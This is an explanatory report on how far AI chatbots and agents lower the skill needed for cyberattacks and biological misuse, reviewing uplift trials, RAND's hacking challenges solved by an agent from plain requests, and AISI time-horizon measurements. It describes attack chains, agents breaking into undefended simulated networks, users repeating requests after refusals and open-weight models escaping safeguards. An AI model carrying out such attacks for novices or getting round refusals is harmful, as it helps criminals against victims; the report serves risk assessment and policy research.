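# How much skill do people need to misuse AI agents?

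## What does it mean for AI to lower the skill needed to cause harm?

AI lowers the skill needed to cause harm when it lets someone carry out a harmful operation with less training, practice or hired help than it used to require. Most of these operations are digital, such as breaking into computer networks, extorting their owners and running covert influence campaigns, but the worry extends to planning physical attacks. The skill required has long limited who can do such things. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) observe that advanced cyberattacks have required time, expertise, tools and infrastructure, which kept complex attacks mostly in the hands of well-resourced groups. If AI can supply the expertise, more people will be able to carry out harmful operations, though how many more and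 which people depends on exactly what it supplies.

### Agents, safeguards and novices

A chatbot answers in text and leaves the user to act on the answer. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal using software tools. Its scaffold is the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and a way to chain steps together. If a program keeps crashing, a chatbot can suggest causes for the user to test. An agent can run the program, read the error, change the code and run it again, and may need no further input from the user before the program is fixed.

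Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent in the research literature or in industry, and there is no agreement on how independent a system must be to count as one. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. That requirement is awkward for studying misuse, because researchers need to find out how much a person still has to do. It seems better to treat independence as a matter of degree and to use a separate term, autonomous capability, for what an agent achieves with almost no human contribution.

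Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to refuse, detect or block harmful use of a model. They work only while users have to go through the provider to reach the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without going through the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work offline and outside any oversight.

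A low-skill actor is a person or group that lacks the specialist training a harmful operation used to require. A novice is a study participant who lacks training in the field being tested. Researchers use novices to stand in for low-skill actors, but the match is imperfect. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, and heard that researchers cannot recruit real attackers and instead use students and professionals, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ.

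The term "low-skill" also conflates two kinds of skill, since a person may know nothing about computer security but be very good at using AI models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied players in a capture-the-flag event, a security exercise in which players prove they have solved a challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. Players with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience reached competitive scores, while players with moderate security knowledge and no AI experience solved few challenges. So someone with no security training who has spent a year working with agents may be a more capable attacker than a security student who hasn't.

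### What the barrier is made of

Someone who wants to break into a company's network, copy its files and demand money for them has to complete a series of steps, all of which must succeed. This series is called the attack chain. Completing it takes several quite different things, and AI helps more with some than with others.

A person first needs to know what the steps are, what order they go in and what the technical terms mean. Chatbots are best at providing this knowledge. They can explain, translate and summarise, and tailor the answer to the person asking, which search engines do badly.

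Execution means doing the steps. A chatbot can draft code, but the user has to run it in the right place, notice when it fails and paste the error message back into the chat. Much of the difficulty for a beginner lies in this back-and-forth, which an agent handles itself.

Judging whether a step worked is a skill that is easy to overlook. Steps in a technical operation often fail silently or seem to succeed when they have not. A chatbot can judge only what the user reports, and a user who does not know which detail matters will report the wrong one. An agent reads the results itself and can try again, but it can also misread them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed losing track of an operation's progress and failing to recover from simple errors among the common failures of agents. Agents have improved since, but an untrained user is still poorly placed to catch such mistakes.

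Tools and access cover everything the operator must have: software, servers, accounts, a way into the target and, for a physical attack, materials. A chatbot can do little more than give advice about these. An agent can write software and search a system for a way in, but somebody still has to provide the computer it runs on, the account it runs under and a way to pay for both. Old, ready-made scripts had removed part of this barrier long before language models arrived. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground cybercrime communities, found that they already relied heavily on such scripts, and that up to the end of 2025 low-skill actors got little from AI coding tools by comparison.

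Avoiding detection is harder to delegate to AI. A chatbot can explain in general terms how investigators trace people, and an agent can follow instructions to be discreet. But an agent that runs on a company's servers also creates new evidence, because the company can see what the user asked for and what the agent did.

Then the operator has to turn that success into money or some other effect. A thief earns nothing from stolen files until someone pays for them and the payment arrives safely. Propaganda needs an audience, and Bengio and colleagues note that distributing content often costs more than producing it. A chatbot can draft the ransom note or the post, and an agent can carry on the correspondence and manage the accounts, but neither can make a victim pay or make strangers believe what they read.

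### From improvement to contribution

A person using a chatbot still carries out the operation themselves, so the natural thing to measure is how much better they do with its help. Researchers call this uplift, and they measure it against how well the same kind of person does with the tools otherwise available.

If the user states a goal and the agent does the rest, the user's own ability hardly matters, and an average improvement in human performance describes the situation poorly. With agents, it becomes more important to ask how little the user must contribute, including whether they have to name the target, choose the method, spot errors or restart a stalled program. Similarly, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed that one measure of an AI model's effect could be the expertise a task still requires with AI, judged for instance by how complex the user's instructions have to be.

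Two studies from the research institute RAND show how AI agents can lower the skill needed for hacking tasks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which nearly all participants failed the harder security challenges, with or without chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), an agent solved all of the same challenges when given plain requests that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The person only had to install the agent, make the requests and step in when a process hung. No defender was trying to stop the agent, so the result is evidence about the knowledge, execution and some of the judgement needed, but very little evidence about the rest of the barrier.

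People who misuse AI agents may still need skill, but of a different kind. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded in its *attack navigator* report that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. Orchestration means arranging models and tools so that they carry out an operation together. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught misusing its own models, so it may not be a good guide to attackers who hide well or run open-weight models. If the conclusion holds more widely, AI has partly changed which skills an attacker needs, as well as how much skill. Anthropic has asked a similar question about lawful work: whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through a complex technical job.

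### Why uplift needs two numbers

Organisations define even the simpler idea of uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to what malicious people could do, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The comparison group matters as much as the definition. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies let this group use internet search, while others allow alternative software or human experts. As AI spreads into everyday tools, the comparison group performs better, so measured uplift can shrink even as an untrained person becomes able to achieve more.

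Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises untrained people's success rate from 10% to 20% and trained people's from 60% to 70%.

| Group (invented figures) | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| Trained | 60% | 70% | 10 points | about 1.17 |

The model's effect on the two groups can be reported as a difference or as a ratio, and both are correct. The difference is the same for each group, at ten extra successes per hundred attempts. The ratio compares each group's success rate with where it started, so the model doubles the success of the untrained but barely changes that of the trained. A ratio can look dramatic when the starting rate is tiny. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but adds only nine successes per thousand attempts. Neither measure accounts for how many people try. If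 each person tries once, that rise means about one extra success among a hundred people and 900 among a hundred thousand.

An attack chain succeeds only if every step does. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step to 80%, the chain succeeds about 33% of the time, so a modest gain at each step produces a tenfold gain overall. But if four steps have a 50% chance and the last, collecting the money, has a 2% chance, the chain succeeds 0.125% of the time. Even if AI made the first four steps certain, the chain would succeed only 2% of the time, though that is sixteen times more often than before. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues focus their tests on bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker.

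Published results are hard to compare because some give a ratio and others compare the average scores of two groups. Among the weapons-related trials covered in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), one reports that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, while others compare group averages. Aguirre and colleagues give both kinds of figure for different outcomes, and most of their estimates are not statistically significant.

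### Capability, uplift and harm

People discussing AI misuse often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a model can do a task, that a novice can use the model to get the task done, and that real harm has increased.

A novice may be unable to get a model to do something it is capable of, because they may not know what to ask for, may not recognise a wrong answer, or may run into a refusal. Agents narrow this gap because they require less of the user. If an agent completes a task alone from a plain request, that comes close to showing both that the model can do the task and that a novice could get it to.

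Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability test identifies a hazard and gives some indication of how often it might occur, but doesn't measure whether attackers would adopt the method or how much damage it would do. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information such as passwords. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by the end of 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. Another count of attacks dropped suddenly that year, which the organisation that published it attributed to the closure of a free web domain service. Writing the emails was probably never the main difficulty in phishing. These are early figures, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models. Bengio and colleagues, with later data, judged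 it very likely that AI had contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes, but they also warn that a rise in recorded cyberattacks may reflect better detection.

The risk AI adds also depends on people's motivation and patience. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to model them. A developer estimates how much time a novice would need to carry out a harmful act, and how many novices would be willing to spend that much time, first without the AI assistant and then with it. The difference in risk is what the assistant adds. On this view, cutting a task from six months to two weeks matters only if some people would spend two weeks on it but not six months.

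AI can also increase harm without lowering the skill needed to cause it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. If *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* is right that the people in the underground who use AI coding tools effectively were already skilled, the same criminals could commit more crime. A rise in attacks would not by itself show that beginners had joined in.

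### Criminals, loners and state employees

Low-skill actors differ in what they lack. A low-skill criminal wants money, can buy ready-made tools and stolen access, and can fail often because one paying victim in a thousand may be enough. The hard part is likely to be collecting and hiding the proceeds. Someone who acts alone from ideology doesn't need to collect anything, but usually has no suppliers or colleagues and may get only one attempt, so knowledge, judgement and the risk of being discovered while preparing all matter more.

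Unskilled staff who work for a state are a third case. Their employer may provide wages, equipment, targets and protection from arrest, which is most of what the criminal and the loner are missing. They may still lack technical ability, which is what an agent can best supply. "State-linked" describes who directs or pays for an operation, not the skill of the person at the keyboard, who may be an expert, a contractor or a clerk with a quota of social media posts. The industry's label for organised and often state-backed hackers, "advanced persistent threat", makes it easier to confuse the two. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on records of such groups using Google's Gemini model, and the uses they list include looking up published software flaws and getting help with scripts. This does not prove a lack of skill, since experts look things up too, but it gives no reason to assume that hackers are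 highly skilled because a state sponsors them.

Any estimate of risk therefore has to specify the skill level it assumes. Some AI companies do this in their capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which their safety policies require stronger protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold that concerns a "moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. A model below that threshold could still greatly help a beginner with simpler aims.

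## How much did chatbots help novices in controlled trials?

In controlled trials run in 2025 and early 2026, chatbots helped novices start difficult technical work and get further into it, but there is no clear evidence that they helped novices finish. The gains were large when novices only had to solve biology problems on a computer, but small or uncertain when they had to complete a whole attack chain or do practical laboratory work. In nearly all of these trials, participants typed questions into a chatbot and carried out the steps themselves.

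### How an uplift trial works

Human uplift trials are designed like medical trials. Researchers recruit people of a known skill level, give a randomly chosen half access to AI, set everyone the same tasks and compare the two groups' results.

Researchers first have to decide who counts as a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of practical laboratory work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted only people with two weeks or less of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote hypothetical attack plans. That trial set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. In three of its four fields, participants needed at least one relevant university course but could not have finished a degree in the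 subject. The minimum excludes complete beginners, who may have the most to gain from AI but may also be the worst at using its answers.

Researchers then randomly assign who gets the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest or most technical might pick it, and researchers could mistake the effect of their ability for the effect of the AI. In a small trial, random assignment can still put most of the stronger participants in one group. One solution is to pair people of similar experience and randomise within each pair, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues did in *Beyond Automation* (2026).

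The comparison group usually gets the internet but no AI, which is harder to arrange now that search engines show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the devices they handed out and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend. The AI group had the same internet access plus the chatbots, so the trial measured what chatbots add to the internet rather than whether a chatbot is better than a search engine.

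Next, researchers must choose what to measure, such as how many people finish, how accurate their answers are, how long they take or how far they get before giving up. A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to grade, because the participant has either found the hidden text or not. Other work needs judges, who might favour one group if they knew whose work it was. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected samples labelled only with a code and mixed the two groups' samples before passing them to staff who did not know who had used AI.

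Finally, researchers compare the groups. They should choose the main outcome and the statistical test before they see the results, because someone who measures twenty things will probably find a striking difference in one of them by luck. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A huge trial can detect a trivial gain, so a statistically significant difference isn't necessarily important. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* therefore counts an improvement as material only if it is both statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the rating scale. The improvement must also appear both when people use AI to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise a plan they wrote without it. This strict rule helps prevent false alarms but makes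 a real effect easier to miss.

### RAND's trial of hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, giving half of them access to chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks formed three complete attack chains and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and using software vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

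Almost nobody completed the harder chains, so the trial's main figures come from the easiest one. On that chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with chatbots among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues describe their completion estimates as generally insignificant, and the speed differences were not significant either.

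The speed figures cover only the people who finished, so the two groups being compared are no longer random halves of the participants. If chatbots helped some weaker novices finish, those novices were probably slow, and the figure of 2.2 would understate how much the chatbots helped.

If novices do gain more than technical people, chatbots narrow the gap between them. Other studies have also found this "skill-levelling". Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes something similar in security competitions, where the advantage of AI-assisted teams shrank as skill rose. But novices could also gain more simply because people who can already do most of an easy task have less room to improve.

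Novices gained most on the first questions in the chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would have made people better at every step. If a beginner doesn't understand the terms in the first question or know how to look at the system it asks about, a chatbot can get them past the point where they would otherwise have given up. It may help much less an hour later, when a step has failed for a reason the beginner can't describe.

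Onboarding could still add a lot of risk, because it may lead more people to try. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to fix known vulnerabilities. But help with the early steps produces few extra successes while the later steps remain hard. This is one reason RAND also wants future studies to focus on bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

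Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer a question, and 40% of them had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the effect of chatbots with safeguards. People using an equally good model without safeguards would presumably have gained more.

### Why a large gain can be statistically insignificant

In a small trial, a gain of 18 percentage points can depend on the results of a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 novices work without AI and 30 work with it, and that about ten of the first group (32%) and fifteen of the second (50%) finish. If two or three people in each group had by chance done better or worse, the gap might have vanished or doubled.

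The standard error expresses how much the difference would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people:

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 30 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 30) ≈ 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from roughly −6 to +42 points. The true effects reasonably compatible with the data therefore include slight harm, no effect and more than twice the observed gain. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not significant. With 120 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 30 points, and the 18-point gain would be significant.

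Splitting RAND's 157 participants by AI access and technical background leaves about 39 per group on average, not many more than in the invented example. The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it compares two uncertain gains. If the technical groups had also contained 30 people each, with results that varied as much, the interval around that 13-point gap would extend about 35 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe their evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited.

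The harder chains have a different problem. When nearly everyone in both groups fails, the overall success rate doesn't show whether the chatbot was useless or helped people complete most of the stages. Adding participants would help only slightly. Scoring each stage separately is better, and the pattern across stages is what revealed the onboarding effect.

A small trial can produce a clear result if the effect is large enough. Yu and colleagues recruited only 40 people for a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a network. They paired people mainly by experience of such work and gave one person in each pair an agent. Everyone had eight hours. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher and reported more valid security weaknesses. If the agent made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The average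 score was 65.95 with the agent and 26.75 without it, although the best score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

Perhaps more important than the score is how far people got. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses on machines inside the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. Yu and colleagues matched people on experience instead of recruiting novices, so their results are evidence about what an agent adds for people who test networks, not about what a complete beginner would have achieved. Still, the contrast with RAND's chatbot trial is large enough to suggest that a tool that carries out steps itself helps people much more than one that explains them.

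### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Two biology studies published in early 2026 used many of the same models and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, typically on a single task.

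AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.5 times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with AI did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight sets of problems. Experts with only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

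In this study, novices with access to AI often did worse than the models did alone. On one set, AI alone scored 49%, while novices who could use AI scored 25%. Most of the novices tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They may have scored lower because they could not judge the answers and rejected some correct ones.

AI failed to help on only one set of problems, for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper that the problem was based on. People without AI scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that nobody needed a chatbot to find the right source because everyone already had the paper. This fits RAND's onboarding result, but it only suggests that the measured benefit of AI depends on the comparison group, since the researchers also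 left out part of the instructions for this set by mistake and some models refused to answer.

The study has other weaknesses. Many of the answers came from the ten non-scientists, whom the researchers switched between conditions in a fixed order rather than at random. A new model also became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it and it had no significant effect on the results. These problems seem unlikely to explain a threefold difference, but the exact size of the gain is less certain than the interval implies.

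Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to practical work. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks using non-hazardous or low-risk materials. The researchers gave them goals but not methods, and they chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before random assignment to groups. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

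The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but it isn't strong evidence against one either, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Chatbots could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

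Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and skilled forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the gain Hong and colleagues had planned for. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

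The results on individual tasks are a little more favorable to AI. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group, a 13.5-point difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059, against a threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for the greater chance of a significant result by luck. They also combined all five tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that AI gives a modest benefit, though it may give none.

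As in RAND's trial, AI helped people make progress on tasks more than it helped them finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it completed the step; the exception was the final step of one task. People with AI also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as people without it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using chatbots came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

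The popularity of videos suggests that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. Frequent incorrect advice from the chatbots was another barrier, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit, although a novice with perfect instructions would still have to carry them out.

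The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation for the gap in results than differences between models, since participants in both studies had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A laboratory task requires a series of correct decisions and physical actions, and a mistake may not show until days later, whereas a written answer only needs to be right once. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) notes that uplift studies in biology have generally asked people to develop hypothetical attack scenarios or laboratory protocols. These on-screen tests can show that a novice can get the knowledge, but they are poor evidence that the novice can use it.

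The same warning applies less strongly to hacking, because much of the real work also happens on a screen. Breaking into a realistic practice network resembles the crime more closely than a biology quiz resembles laboratory work, even if the exercise leaves out alert defenders and the problem of getting paid.

### What makes these trials hard to run and interpret

Paskov and colleagues interviewed the 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, before RAND's hacking trial began. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110, and three were not expected to be published. The practitioners described nine problems and suggested nine partly overlapping remedies. The table gives the main remedies for each problem.

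| Problem | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the routes to a goal | Shared libraries of tasks, with scores for partial progress |
| Comparison groups have different tools in different studies | Agreed conventions for choosing and describing the comparison |
| Researchers cannot recruit the people they most want to study | Natural experiments, such as staggered product launches |
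| Participants differ in their experience with AI, and the public's experience keeps growing | Measuring experience, balancing the groups by it, or training everyone |
| The model changes during the study | Fixed versions that the provider keeps available |
| People in the comparison group use AI anyway, or learn from those who have it | Monitoring, blocked websites, separate groups and an amnesty for admitting it |
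| Participants know whether they have AI | Blinded graders and later statistical checks |
| Secrecy prevents full reporting of methods | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for restricted audiences |
| Results may not hold for later models or users | Better records of the model, participants and comparison |

The problem most specific to AI is that models change during a study. One interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the two groups remain comparable, but the result no longer describes a single version of the model. If it reaches some participants first, the comparison may be unfair. Researchers can do little about this without the provider's help. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group new models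 as companies released them, which is realistic but means the trial can't be repeated exactly.

Trial results may also depend on how familiar participants are with AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected a novice who had never used generative AI to gain very little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can train participants beforehand, though four hours may not be enough. In the laboratory trial, some people barely used the chatbots while others used them heavily. The heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the task Hong and colleagues examined, so time spent with a chatbot is evidently a poor measure of skill with it.

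Another interviewee distinguished two questions that people often confuse: how well people can use a model today, and how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to answer the second, because it may be unable to withdraw an open-weight model later. Trials mostly measure how well people can use a model today. Trials that gave participants extra training or recruited experienced AI users would better indicate future use, but their participants would be less like today's public.

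Contamination of the comparison group seems easier to manage, at least in a supervised setting. After the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people who were supposed to work without AI admitted to using it occasionally for study, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Keeping the comparison group from using AI would be harder in a long trial in people's homes.

Participants' expectations are harder to control for because a chatbot has no placebo. People who know they have powerful AI may try harder, and those who know they don't may give up sooner. RAND's onboarding effect includes motivation, so some of it could come from participants' belief in the chatbot rather than from its answers. It is debatable whether researchers should remove the effect of expectations, because someone considering a real crime would also know they had AI and might attempt it for that reason.

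Natural experiments look least useful for studying misuse. When a company releases a product to some customers before others, researchers can compare the two groups without recruiting anyone. This works well for measuring how AI affects ordinary jobs, but criminals are hard to identify among the customers and have good reason to hide what they achieve. Researchers will probably still need trials in which other people stand in for criminals. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

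Careful trials are also slow. RAND stopped testing in January 2026 and published its results in May. By then, its researchers already had access to agents that could solve every one of the trial's challenges in under an hour, Sperisen and colleagues reported in June.

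## What can an agent do when its user has no expertise?

By December 2026, an agent given only a general goal could break into a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Almost all the evidence comes from tests in which specialists ran the agent. These tests are good evidence that the user no longer has to know how the attack works, but much weaker evidence about what an untrained criminal could do to a real company, where someone may notice the attack and stop it.

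### RAND's challenges, repeated with an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen and colleagues put the cost of running the models at less than $20 for the whole set.

RAND had set the same challenges in its chatbot trial, so an easier test can't explain why the agent did so much better than the participants. But RAND used newer models this time and also had them carry out the steps themselves instead of advising a person. A 2026 chatbot might have taken some participants further, and an agent built on a 2025 model might have failed. This hardly matters for judging the risk today, since anyone who installs a current agent gets both improvements.

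The time and cost figures are slightly less reliable because a model came across the progress a different model had already made on a target and built on it, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a danger in its own right, because a company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave behind progress that the next attacker's agent can use.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that complex hacking tasks are now accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code. They also think it reasonable to assume that "very soon, if not now", unskilled people will be able to exploit many systems whose owners haven't installed fixes for known flaws. Untrained attackers used to get their scripts ready-made, but an agent can write scripts for them on demand.

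However, no novice took part in the repeat, and the researchers' own security knowledge may have helped even though their prompts were plain. They knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had reason to keep going, and they could probably tell a stuck process from a slow one. Finding the hidden text also confirmed each success, whereas an untrained person attacking a real company may have to rely on the agent's report that the attack worked.

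It still seems fairly safe to assume that novices could do what the researchers did in the challenges, because a chatbot can talk a beginner through the little that the researchers had to do. It is much less certain that the results would apply to real companies, because RAND's targets had known weaknesses and nobody was watching them. Sperisen and colleagues themselves call for tests in which defenders can detect and counter the attack, and they point out that tests of attack alone ignore whatever AI adds to defence.

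### How long a task can an agent finish alone?

RAND's challenges were too easy to show the limit of the agent's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, looks for that limit by measuring time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need.

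AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means AISI would expect the model to succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite.

A model's horizon is a rough guide to how much expertise the user has to supply. Suppose a job would take an expert 20 hours. If the model can be trusted only with 16-minute pieces, someone with training has to divide up the job, check each piece and decide what comes next. A model with a horizon of many hours does most of the dividing and checking itself.

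AISI starts with a set of self-contained tasks in which the model must find and exploit weaknesses in a system. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the whole set, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 80%. A simple version of such a curve is:

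P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model that completes half of four-hour tasks will complete 80% of one-hour tasks. A business that wants to automate its accounts may need a success rate of at least 80%. An attacker who can retry easily could manage with a much lower rate, so the 80% horizon may understate how useful a model is to a criminal.

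In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. After a year, a 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. As of late October 2026, AISI had not published a newer blog post on the doubling rate. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

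The estimate's main weakness is a shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without failures to fit the curve to, AISI can say that the model's time horizon is long but not how long. AISI also checked whether any single model was driving the trend before Mythos Preview. Leaving out one model at a time kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but this check doesn't make up for the missing tasks.

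### Money in place of skill

All these horizons depend on how much computation the model may use. AISI measures this in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and capped each task at 2.5 million so that it could compare models over time. The cap also makes models look less able than they are.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that raising the cap to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the model could use at least 10 million tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens.

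The cap also affects the measured rate of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Dividing the published doubling time of 4.7 months by 1.6 gives about 2.9 months. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period, but it suggests that the published figure overstates the doubling time for an attacker with money to spend.

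An agent can use more computation on one long attempt, in which it explores and corrects its mistakes, or on several separate attempts, of which only one has to work. Both approaches work best when the agent can check its own results, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded. In AISI's tests on healthcare questions, where such checks are hard, extra computation soon stopped helping. In hacking, therefore, money can replace a good deal of skill. A user who can't diagnose a failure can pay for the agent to keep trying, at least while no defender reacts to the failed attempts.

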